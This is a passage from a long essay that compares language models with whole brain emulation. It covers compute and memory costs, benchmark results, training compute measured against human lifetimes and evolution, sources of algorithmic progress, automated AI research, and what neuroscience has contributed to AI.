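| Everything a PC of 2000 could manage | 10⁸ to 10⁹ | 1,000 to 10,000 times less |
| Run Mistral Large 4 at ten tokens a second, short text | 10¹² | 1 |
| Match the brain, by Moravec's estimate | 10¹⁴ | 100 times more |
| Match the brain's tasks, by Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 times more |
| Emulate the neurons, event-driven | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300,000 times more |
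| Emulate the neurons, updating every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 14 million times more |

Moravec's and Carlsmith's figures cover seeing, hearing and moving as well as thinking, so the model does less than the brain. A ratio of 100 or 1,000 therefore overstates how much more efficient the model is.

Memory is harder to provide than arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up about a terabyte, because idle parameters have to stay in memory too. Mistral also offers a compressed version that runs on four NVIDIA B200 chips, according to Stanciuc. Those chips hold less than 800 gigabytes in total, so most parameters in that version must take up less than a byte.

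Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the ratio of memory to speed has stayed constant throughout the history of computing. A computer with that ratio would suit Large 4, which needs about one byte of memory for each operation per second. But speed has since grown faster than memory. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate does about 80 times as many operations per second as Large 4 needs, but has only 25 gigabytes of memory.

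Data centres get around this by using each parameter a chip reads from memory for many people's requests at once. NVIDIA claims that its chips can produce more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt with Mistral Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters, while each user receives 40 tokens a second. One megawatt would then serve 125,000 users at 8 watts each, less than half of what a brain uses. This is a vendor's figure for an older model under favourable conditions, and someone running a private copy would use far more power.

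Large 4 is also not the strongest model. In Mistral's own blind comparison, graders preferred code by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 78 percent of cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them. A model would need a hundred times as many active parameters as Large 4 to reach Moravec's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at ten tokens a second.

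### The cost of a finished task

A price per token is a poor guide to what a piece of work costs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo, about 3,000 tokens. A leading model writes it for 3 to 9 cents, at $10 to $30 per million tokens. A senior professional who takes three hours at $200 an hour costs $600. An emulated professional working at human speed would take the same three hours on 20,000 H100s, which at $40,000 an hour in total would cost $120,000.

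These figures are rough, and the essay's author concedes that the comparisons aren't all like for like. The price of the model's memo covers only the finished text, but current models often reason at length before they answer, and the customer pays for the reasoning tokens too. With 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the memo would cost $1 to $3 and take about 10¹⁶ FLOP on a model like Large 4, not counting attention. By Moravec's estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations in three hours.

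Software tasks use far more tokens. Mistral's own chart of coding tasks shows the average per task in millions. Five million tokens would take 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on Large 4, again not counting attention. If a programmer took eight hours to do the same task, her brain would do about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations by Moravec's estimate. That is about six times as much computing as the model would use, down from a factor of 100.

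Failed attempts raise the cost further. Large 4 scores 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 41 percent of the time, and a programmer paid $200 an hour needs fifteen minutes to check each one. A success then costs

($10 + $50) ÷ 0.41 ≈ $146

Most of this cost comes from checking. A model that succeeded 95 percent of the time would lower the cost to $63 even if it used as much computing. So for work that people have to check, reliability can matter more than the price of running the model.

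### What the strongest systems can do

In late 2026 the strongest systems outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of hard thinking. Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems whose fourth tier is research-level. The best score on that tier was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only problem that no AI had solved before.

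ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to quick learning. It puts the player in small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored under 1 percent. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software around the model, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what stays in the model's context. The lower score is the fairer comparison with other models, but the higher one shows that Astra can do nearly all of the tasks with suitable software.

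METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, which suits models better than jobs that have vague goals and involve other people.

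A system with a 16-hour horizon also fails half the time on tasks of that length, a rate few employers would accept from a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that even when OpenAI's agents successfully completed research tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in on more than half of them. Many people would also need help with such tasks, but they usually know when to ask for it.

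Large 4 also falls short at learning on the job, because its parameters stay fixed while it works. It can use what fits in its million-token context, about 670,000 words, and it can keep notes. An office worker who reads and hears 20,000 words a day would fill that context in about seven weeks. After that, the model has to rely on summaries, whereas a person in her second year at a firm has picked up a great deal that she never wrote down.

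Closing this gap might not take much more arithmetic. A training step takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, so a version of Large 4 that learned from every token would still need only a few times 10¹² FLOP/s. But each user would need a separate set of changed parameters, which makes it harder for thousands of people to share one copy. Nobody has shown that such training would give a model what a person gains from a year's experience, so the computing required could be much greater.

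Robots are further behind and still fail at most household tasks. "Human-level" therefore fairly describes these systems on many well-defined tasks done at a keyboard, but not yet on a whole job over several years, and certainly not on physical work. A model like Large 4, running at 10¹² FLOP/s, does only part of what the brain does, and there is no good way to say what fraction.

### The same ability on smaller machines

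Developers now use big computers to produce efficient language models that run on small ones, much as Moravec expected for robots. They often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and also train small models longer and on better data.

In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with the best open models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. The small models matched the leading models' scores after roughly six to twelve months. Epoch AI cautioned that developers may tune small models to the tests, so the delay in ordinary use is probably longer.

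Chaojun Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Densing law of LLMs*, found that the best open models' ability per parameter doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model needs about a tenth as many parameters a year later to get the same score. With 4-bit parameters, Large 4 takes up about 525 gigabytes, or 22 times the memory of Byrnes's gaming card. If the trend continued, a model with the same test scores would fit on the card in about sixteen months.

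That is an extrapolation from benchmarks, and the trend can't continue forever. A small model may match a large one at solving problems, but it has less room for facts, so it may store much less about, say, Portuguese tax law. It could look facts up, as people do, but only if it can identify what to look for.

Models can also use less computing by using fewer tokens. Mistral reports that Large 4 roughly ties with a rival model, GLM-5.3, on a coding index from the firm Artificial Analysis while using 47 percent fewer tokens per task. Between the preview and the release three weeks later, Large 4's Terminal-Bench score rose from 28 to 41 percent, while it wrote 30 percent fewer tokens. Both savings are separate from any cut in the number of parameters. However, developers tend to use the computing they save on harder tasks, so the computing used by the strongest systems hasn't fallen in the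 same way.

### A PC of 2000 and a PC of 2026

Moravec's warning about size has held up so far for a PC of 2000, since every program that comes close to human ability needs many times the power and memory of such a machine. On a PC that did a billion operations a second, Large 4 would need 100 seconds per token, and the 3,000-token memo would take three and a half days. At 100 million operations a second, the memo would take five weeks. These times assume that the model fits in the PC's memory, but even the 4-bit version is about 4,000 times too big for 128 megabytes.

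A much smaller model wouldn't fit either. NVIDIA lists a version of Mistral's Ministral 3 with 3 billion parameters, which runs on today's home PCs. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.5 gigabytes, twelve times the memory of that old PC, and it isn't human-level. No program written so far supports McCarthy's belief that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. The belief could still be true of a program nobody has found, because existing models only show how much computing is enough for what they do.

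The warning's point about speed no longer seems right for intellectual work on a 2026 PC. A gaming card comes close to the 10¹⁴ operations per second that Moravec expected of cheap machines in the 2020s, far more than Large 4 needs to write faster than a person talks. The best models still need more memory than a desktop PC has, though equally able models may fit on one within a year or two.

The warning could still prove right for abilities that no program has yet. If learning from years of experience, or controlling a hand as well as a person does, takes a thousand times as much computing as today's models use, a complete human-level program won't run on a gaming PC for a long time. Byrnes's bet that a gaming PC could run a von Neumann-level scientist is easier to believe than it was in 2023 because of the models that now fit on one, though none of them has reached that level.

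## How hard it has been to find the algorithms

People wrote a training program for Mistral Large 4 rather than the rules by which it chooses its next word. Computers running that program searched for a trillion numbers that made the model work. Developers can therefore now do much of the search for an abstract program by buying computer time by the hour. One of the largest training runs with a published estimate used about 500 times as much computation as a human brain does in 32 years, but a tiny fraction of what the evolution of brains involved. People also had to find the training methods, and the effort that took is much harder to quantify.

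### Leaving the search to a computer

Before a training run, people choose an architecture, an objective and data. The architecture fixes which sums the program computes and in what order, but leaves millions or billions of parameters blank. The objective is a measure of error, such as how little probability the program gave to the word that really came next. The computer starts with random parameters, runs the program on some of the data, and uses backpropagation to work out how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger. In the simplest version, it then adjusts every parameter like this:

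*w*(new) = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *w* is the parameter, *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error rises as *w* rises, and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this many thousands of times.

This beats testing programs at random because each pass shows which way to move every parameter at once. Since a training step takes about three times as many operations as running the model,

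training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives the 3 × 10²³ FLOP mentioned earlier.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this kind of method was always going to win. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of computation come out ahead "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers had worked as if the amount of computation available would stay the same, so they built in their own knowledge instead. Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so people should build in only the methods for discovering them. McCarthy had taken heavy computation as a sign that programmers didn't understand the problem, but Sutton thought they mostly don't need to understand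 it.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador raises a serious objection in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Convolutional networks, one of the main advances in machine vision, have built into their wiring the human knowledge that a giraffe is a giraffe wherever it stands in the picture. That idea came partly from studies of the visual cortex, not from a bigger computer. He also argues that "general" intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, which only a machine structured much like a brain can match.

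I don't think the second claim has held up for intellectual work. Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since far surpassed that level, though they don't much resemble a brain. His claim that nobody could build a machine to load a dishwasher has held up better. The first claim still stands. People supply some of the structure and the rest comes from computation, so the effort of the search includes whatever effort went into finding the right structure.

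### Lifetimes and evolution

Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that adds up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the figures below for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI.

| What the computation produced | FLOP | Human lifetimes of 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
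| One educated adult | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| Human intelligence, by evolution (Cotra's 2020 estimate) | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ |

Grok 4's total computation is large but affordable. The 100-megawatt site described earlier could do it in about five weeks at peak speed. Developers can therefore already pay for many times the computation that goes into a person's upbringing. If somebody found an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child, the chips to run it would be available.

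The ratio is uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so training Grok 4 took as much computation as a human brain does in 5 to 50,000 lifetimes. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and earlier models, which should count as part of the search. The model and the person also learn different things. The model learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law, but not how to tie a shoe.

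Zador's paper gives another reason not to treat the 500 as a measure of how wasteful machine learning is. Evolution has already shaped much of a child's wiring by birth, as it has for spiders, which are born ready to hunt, and colts, which walk within hours. Zador describes this as an outer loop, in which evolution selects wiring rules over many generations, and an inner loop, in which each animal learns. Training a network from random numbers has to replace both loops, so it should take more than one lifetime's worth of learning. On the other hand, the network can be trained on what millions of people have written, which was never available to evolution.

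The evolution figure counts (as Ahuja and Schmidt explain in *Revisiting the evolution anchor*) the computation done by all animals over evolutionary history. A similar sum shows where a number like that comes from. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each and added a factor of ten for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. At one operation per neuron per second, about the least their figures allow, a billion years comes to

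10²⁵ × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds = 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP

Simulating detailed multi-compartment neurons would take about 10 billion times more computation. Even 10⁴¹ FLOP would take Colossus 2 over two trillion years, so nobody will find a mind by simulating all of evolution.

Nobody would need to repeat all of evolution's search to find the algorithms. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems that had to keep up with parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an engineer could avoid many of these inefficiencies, but they couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

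Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends comparisons like these as limits on the answer. Evolution is a shaky upper limit, though. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that training environments could be far more expensive than the ones AI developers use today. Animals already had the real world to live in, but simulated animals would need a simulated world, which would add to the cost. Shulman and Bostrom answered that a simple artificial world, designed to reward reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature.

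Today's models suggest a way around the problem that takes less computation. Grok 4 used about 200 trillion times less than Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ operations for evolution, and it didn't need a simulation of the environment our ancestors evolved in. But it learned from human text, which evolution had helped to produce. The gap therefore shows that a search can be far shorter than evolution's if it starts from the products of human minds, but it doesn't show how long a search from nothing would take.

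### What went wrong with Cotra's date

Evolution was one of six biological comparisons behind Cotra's median date of 2050, which now looks too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, she was close on how fast computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend, but far off on algorithms. She expected training efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, but it improved by more like 200 percent, or tripled.

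Over ten years, that is the difference between a factor of 14 and a factor of 59,000. Her figure came mainly from a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. The study found that the computation needed fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year, so she had assumed slower progress than her main source reported. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress also depends heavily on the task, and that easy tasks leave much less room for improvement.

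Yudkowsky's warning about undiscovered methods was therefore right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasts based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test the forecasting models much more rigorously, because few of the forecasts have come due and nobody yet knows how well the method works.

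### The luck that survivors can't see

Moravec and Chalmers both argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence blindly, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Whether intelligent life arises on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, all intelligent observers will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. It is therefore hard to estimate the odds from evolution's success on Earth.

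This also weakens Guerzhoy's evolutionary reply to the intractability theorem, since exponentially good luck is exactly what survivors would fail to notice.

How much weaker the argument becomes depends on an unsettled question about probability. In one thought experiment, someone tosses a fair coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she reasons as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. She was certain to get one of those rooms with heads but had a 1 percent chance with tails, so she should be about 99 percent sure of heads. Under the *self-indication assumption*, her existence also favours tails by a hundred to one, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, leaving her with even odds.

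Someone who accepts the second assumption should be nearly certain that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, because a universe where it evolves easily contains far more people to wonder about the question. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this is a strong conclusion to reach without any fossil evidence. Under the first assumption alone, our existence isn't evidence either way, and we need evidence that we wouldn't expect to see if intelligence were hard to evolve and we had just been lucky.

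Clever animals outside our own ancestry are evidence of that kind, because people would still be here to ask the question if octopuses had not become intelligent. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses developed memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants did much the same, starting from more recent ancestors shared with us. So getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's brain probably didn't take extraordinary luck. We can't conclude the same about the first neurons, which evolved only once, or about the last stretch from crow to human.

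The other clue is timing. Suppose that intelligence needs *n* steps in a row, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. Among the rare planets where all *n* happen in time, the share that finish within the first fraction *x* of the habitable period is about *xⁿ*. Humans appeared after roughly 80 percent of the Earth's habitable period had passed. With seven such steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, which is unremarkable. With fifty, it is about one in 70,000. So there were probably only a few such steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

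But the same mathematics sets no upper limit on how unlikely each step was. A step that would normally take a trillion years looks just like one that would take ten billion, because we only see the cases where it happened in time.

Even if the brain evolved by a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident, someone copying it can read off the result with a microscope. So if the brain was hard to evolve, that would be a reason to prefer copying over an independent search for the algorithms. It would be a weaker reason to prefer copying over training on human text, which also uses what evolution produced, though less directly.

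### A gigabyte of instructions

The genome gives a different kind of evidence, about the length of the design. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador compares this with what a full list of the brain's connections would take. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits, and he allows 10¹⁴ synapses:

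10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The genome of the worm C. elegans could easily store a list of the 7,000 synapses among its 302 neurons, which would fit in about 7 kilobytes. A list of the human brain's synapses would be about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold, so the genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can specify the wiring of any number of cells, although a brain built that way couldn't do much.

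Zador calls this constraint the *genomic bottleneck* and suspects that it helps, because short rules are more likely to work in new situations. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) tests the idea on artificial networks by compressing their connections into a much smaller description. The results suggest that this compression steers training towards simple, reusable circuits.

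The human genome describes how to grow a human-level learner, along with the rest of the body, in about 750 megabytes. This partly supports Byrnes's view that the core of intelligence is fairly compact. But 750 megabytes is still a long program, about 19 million lines of code at 40 characters to a line, and nobody knows how much of it concerns the brain. The genome also needs a living cell to carry out its instructions.

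More importantly, a limit on a design's length doesn't limit the work of finding it. The 16-byte encryption key mentioned earlier is far shorter than a genome, and nobody could guess it. A short program is easy to find if partly correct versions already work a little, because the searcher can improve them step by step, but the search may be hopeless if they don't. The genome's size doesn't show which case applies. Evolution did find the design, but for the reasons above, that is only limited evidence about how hard the search is.

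### How fast the methods have improved

Neither evolution nor the genome shows how hard the search is, so researchers' own progress is more important evidence. It is usually measured by how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects the published estimates, whose error bars range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction per year. It gives a best guess of a 10-fold reduction, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

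The estimates vary this widely because the data are poor. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a model's training used, and tests stop being useful within a few years as models get perfect scores. One method is to pick a score and measure how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach it falls. With only a handful of models to compare, this method has occasionally produced rates like 30,000-fold a year.

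The best guess, that training becomes 10 times as efficient each year, is odd. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient to train, yet the two designs aren't that different. If researchers' new ideas can't account for a gain that large, it must have come from somewhere else.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular algorithmic improvements. Most of the improvements reduced the training compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, those tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate effects. An earlier estimate had put the reduction from algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

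Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that are worth more in bigger training runs. The main one is the switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text in order and carries a running memory, to the Transformer, which relies on attention instead. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the training runs of 2023:

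| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| All together | About 3,360× |

The top two rows make up 88 percent of the total, measured in logarithms because the savings multiply. In a small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade's progress might be only a factor of 20.

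If this is right, people needed surprisingly few big ideas, and much of the progress that looked like invention came from more computing power. It also qualifies the bitter lesson, because somebody still had to find a method that used the chips well. The LSTM was also a general learning method, and it improved with more computation, but it fell further behind with every increase. An idea whose advantage appears only in large runs is hard to recognise on a small computer, which may partly explain why good ideas arrived when they did.

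Those figures rest on less evidence than they appear to. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curve by five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained the combinations on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by only 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by 57 percent a year, well short of the threefold annual gain in the best-known estimate. Most of the data gains came from filtering, such as training a classifier to pick out the pages that help a model most. Gains from filtering can't continue forever, because most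 of these collections are selections from the same crawl of the web.

Patel and Han think the main contribution of the work on designs was to let people train much larger models without the run breaking down, which an experiment with small models can't measure. Better filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room to store mediocre text along with the good.

### AI systems as researchers

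AI systems can already do parts of AI research, and if they could do all of it, the search for the algorithms might get much easier. The OpenAI agents mentioned earlier can finish some research tasks of several hours, though often with a person's help. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the forecasting report by Sarma and colleagues, while people directed, checked and revised it. In both cases, people chose the question and judged the answer.

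Filtering data looks especially suitable for automation. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that an automated researcher could simply train models on different data and see which does best. It is less obvious that this kind of trial and error could produce an idea like the Transformer.

The larger question is whether software progress would sustain itself if AI systems did all the research. Suppose that doubling the research effort makes the software 2ʳ times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2ʳ times as many AI researchers. If *r* is 0.5, one doubling leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, so the later gains add up to one more doubling. If *r* is 1.2, each gain is bigger than the one before. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of *r* fall both above and below 1.

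Epoch AI also thinks those estimates err in two directions. Several assume that software efficiency only triples each year, and a faster rate would make a runaway more likely. But they ignore the finding that the biggest efficiency gains depend on scale. If good ideas help only in large training runs, a million AI researchers would still have to take turns using the same data centre. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the related worry that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it.

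Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. They suggest that anyone who expects human-level AI to be far off should reconsider if more than 50 percent of that research is automated. Outsiders can't easily measure this share, and the companies best placed to measure it have commercial reasons not to publish it.

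## Whether one route speeds the other, and which is expected first

AI systems that speed up AI research could also speed up copying brains. Conversely, neuroscientists trying to copy a brain could discover something that AI researchers need, long before any copy worked. Money spent on copying would then help produce an abstract program first.

### What a half-finished emulation might give away

Bostrom expects this to happen, although he co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for emulation. Writing in The Conversation in 2014, he predicted that emulation technology would produce a distorted, "human-ish" mind before a faithful copy. He thought the work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" even before that, meaning programs that borrow some principles from the brain without being biologically realistic. These would count as abstract programs.

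An emulation works only if nearly everything in it is right, whereas a programmer may need only one good idea from the brain and can engineer the rest. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* therefore argues that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problems in emulation would be bad for the world, because it would advance AI without delivering an emulation. Some supporters of emulation see this spillover as a benefit. Schons, in Asimov Press, describes emulations as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions so that people can use them elsewhere.

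In 2011, a two-day workshop held by the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, also concluded that brain-inspired AI would probably come before emulation. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, one reader objected that a simulated neuron is only a component, and that getting from neurons to a mind might be as hard as getting there from transistors. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for making intelligence, and that the brain shows how to put them together.

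The reply is right that the brain is a useful example, but borrowing from it takes some understanding of what its circuits do. Hanson's plan for copying was meant to work without that understanding. A team that only traced the brain's wiring and fitted models of its cells might therefore have little to teach AI programmers. The most likely exception is the brain's learning rules. A copy that can learn must get these rules right, and a programmer who knew them could try them in a network of any design.

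### Three routes and a missing instrument

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the technologies required for AI built from scratch, brain-inspired AI and emulation. All three need computing hardware. AI built from scratch also needs AI research, and brain-inspired AI needs neuroscience, mainly an understanding of general principles. Emulation needs more hardware than brain-inspired AI and much more detailed neuroscience.

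Eth thought emulation would also need large numbers of nanoscale neural probes, sensors small enough to record what happens inside synapses in a living brain. These don't exist yet. Sandberg and Bostrom had instead proposed combining scans of dead tissue with experiments on cells in a dish. Eth doubted this would be enough, since cells can behave differently outside the brain.

The difficulty of finding learning rules supports his view. But he wrote before recent advances in expansion microscopy, which can show some of a synapse's chemistry without any probe. Nobody knows whether scans and laboratory experiments can supply the rest.

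Brain-inspired AI has an advantage over emulation because programmers can fill gaps in their knowledge with their own algorithms. Eth argued that probes could put emulation ahead. Suppose AI built from scratch would arrive in 2040, brain-inspired AI in 2060 and emulation in 2065. If probes brought brain-inspired AI forward by 5 years and emulation by 15, emulation would arrive in 2050, five years before brain-inspired AI but ten years after AI built from scratch. Eth wanted emulation to come first, partly because a copied person would already have human values. Better probes would make emulation first only if AI built from scratch were slow to arrive.

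### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* includes a list of 20 major innovations in deep learning, sorted by how much they owe to neuroscience:

| Influence of neuroscience | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | The idea of a neural network, convolutional networks |
| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning, attention |
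| None | 13 | Backpropagation, the LSTM, the Transformer, mixture of experts |

Temporal-difference learning is an AI method that people can easily mistake for a borrowing from neuroscience. A program using it predicts how much reward is coming, then corrects the prediction as soon as events turn out better or worse than expected, without waiting for the final result. Dopamine neurons in the brain seem to signal the same kind of surprise, but Sutton developed the method from behavioural psychology and a branch of mathematics called dynamic programming, nearly a decade before Wolfram Schultz published the key dopamine finding in 1997. According to the memo, Samuel Gershman argued in 2024 that in most of the standard examples, ideas likewise moved from AI to neuroscience.

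Counting innovations understates how much AI has drawn from the study of the brain, because the neural network matters far more than most of the others, many of which are improvements to it. However, the neural network came from simple facts about neurons, decades before anyone had a connectome. Bostrom's prediction is therefore half right so far. Programs loosely inspired by the brain are well ahead of emulation, but not because of work on emulation.

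This record can't show what better brain maps would contribute, because researchers have had very few of them. Byrnes thinks a whole-brain map would reveal little about how the cortex learns. If the cortex is as uniform as he believes, thousands of small studies have already sampled its circuits. He expects far more from mapping what he calls the Steering Subsystem, the part of the brain that contains the core of people's innate drives. It has a few thousand small groups of neurons with separate jobs, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take three centuries. A connectome would help them choose which to study first.

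Byrnes wants this knowledge so that people can give AI decent motives, and he thinks it is hardly needed for making AI capable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested that AI researchers have neglected the brain's many built-in reward signals, which may help explain how people learn so much from so little data. If Marblestone is right, mapping the circuits behind those signals could also make AI more capable. Neither view has much evidence yet, because nobody has built an AI system from such a map.

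### A hundred million dollars and one day

The memo also contains an estimate of how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress and that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. With $1.5 billion as the middle figure, the gain is

0.03 × ($0.1 billion ÷ $1.5 billion per year) = 0.002 years

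or about 0.7 days. The memo's own central figure is 0.8 days, with a range of 0.2 to 4. The time until human-level AI drops out of the calculation. If AI is further away, there is more progress for neuroscience to contribute to, but the $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done by then.

The 3 percent comes partly from the list of innovations and partly from spending. AI companies and laboratories spend perhaps $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development, and they should be funding a lot more neuroscience if it were worth much more to them. This is weak evidence, because companies can neglect basic research. The memo's author also considered a 20 percent chance per decade of a neuroscience discovery saving AI researchers five years. That averages one year saved per decade, or 10 percent, which would raise the result to between two and three days.

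Anthropic's Claude helped produce these rough figures, and the inputs are uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at only $0.5 billion a year. With that figure, the result is about two days, which still supports the conclusion that a small investment makes little difference.

A more serious problem is that the calculation makes spillover proportional to spending. Bostrom's argument concerns a project that gets close to emulating a human brain, which would cost many billions. Such a project would be much larger than the field the formula compares it with, and might uncover a crucial principle all at once. The estimate is a reasonable guide for somebody with $100 million to spend, but it is hardly any evidence against Bostrom's argument.

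### AI as a tool for copying brains

AI has already helped emulation in a way that is easy to measure. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that biologists have mapped, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. At that rate, the whole brain would take

86 billion × 3.5 ≈ 300 billion hours

At PATHFINDER's speed, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would take about 18 billion hours. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different tissue and may count work differently. If those are hours of human checking, they are still a year's work for 9 million people. Software has to do nearly all of the checking before anyone can map a human brain.

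The memo's author expects advanced AI to do this, leaving physical work as the main obstacle. Technicians or robots would have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and put each one through expansion microscopy. Each block takes four or five days, most of it spent waiting for chemical reactions. More equipment lets a laboratory process more blocks at once, but it doesn't shorten the wait. Finishing in a month instead of a year would take about 190,000 microscopes instead of 16,000.

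Researchers would also need to learn how synapses change. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before an experiment can start, and each detailed measurement destroys the cell. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take, but a million might cost $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

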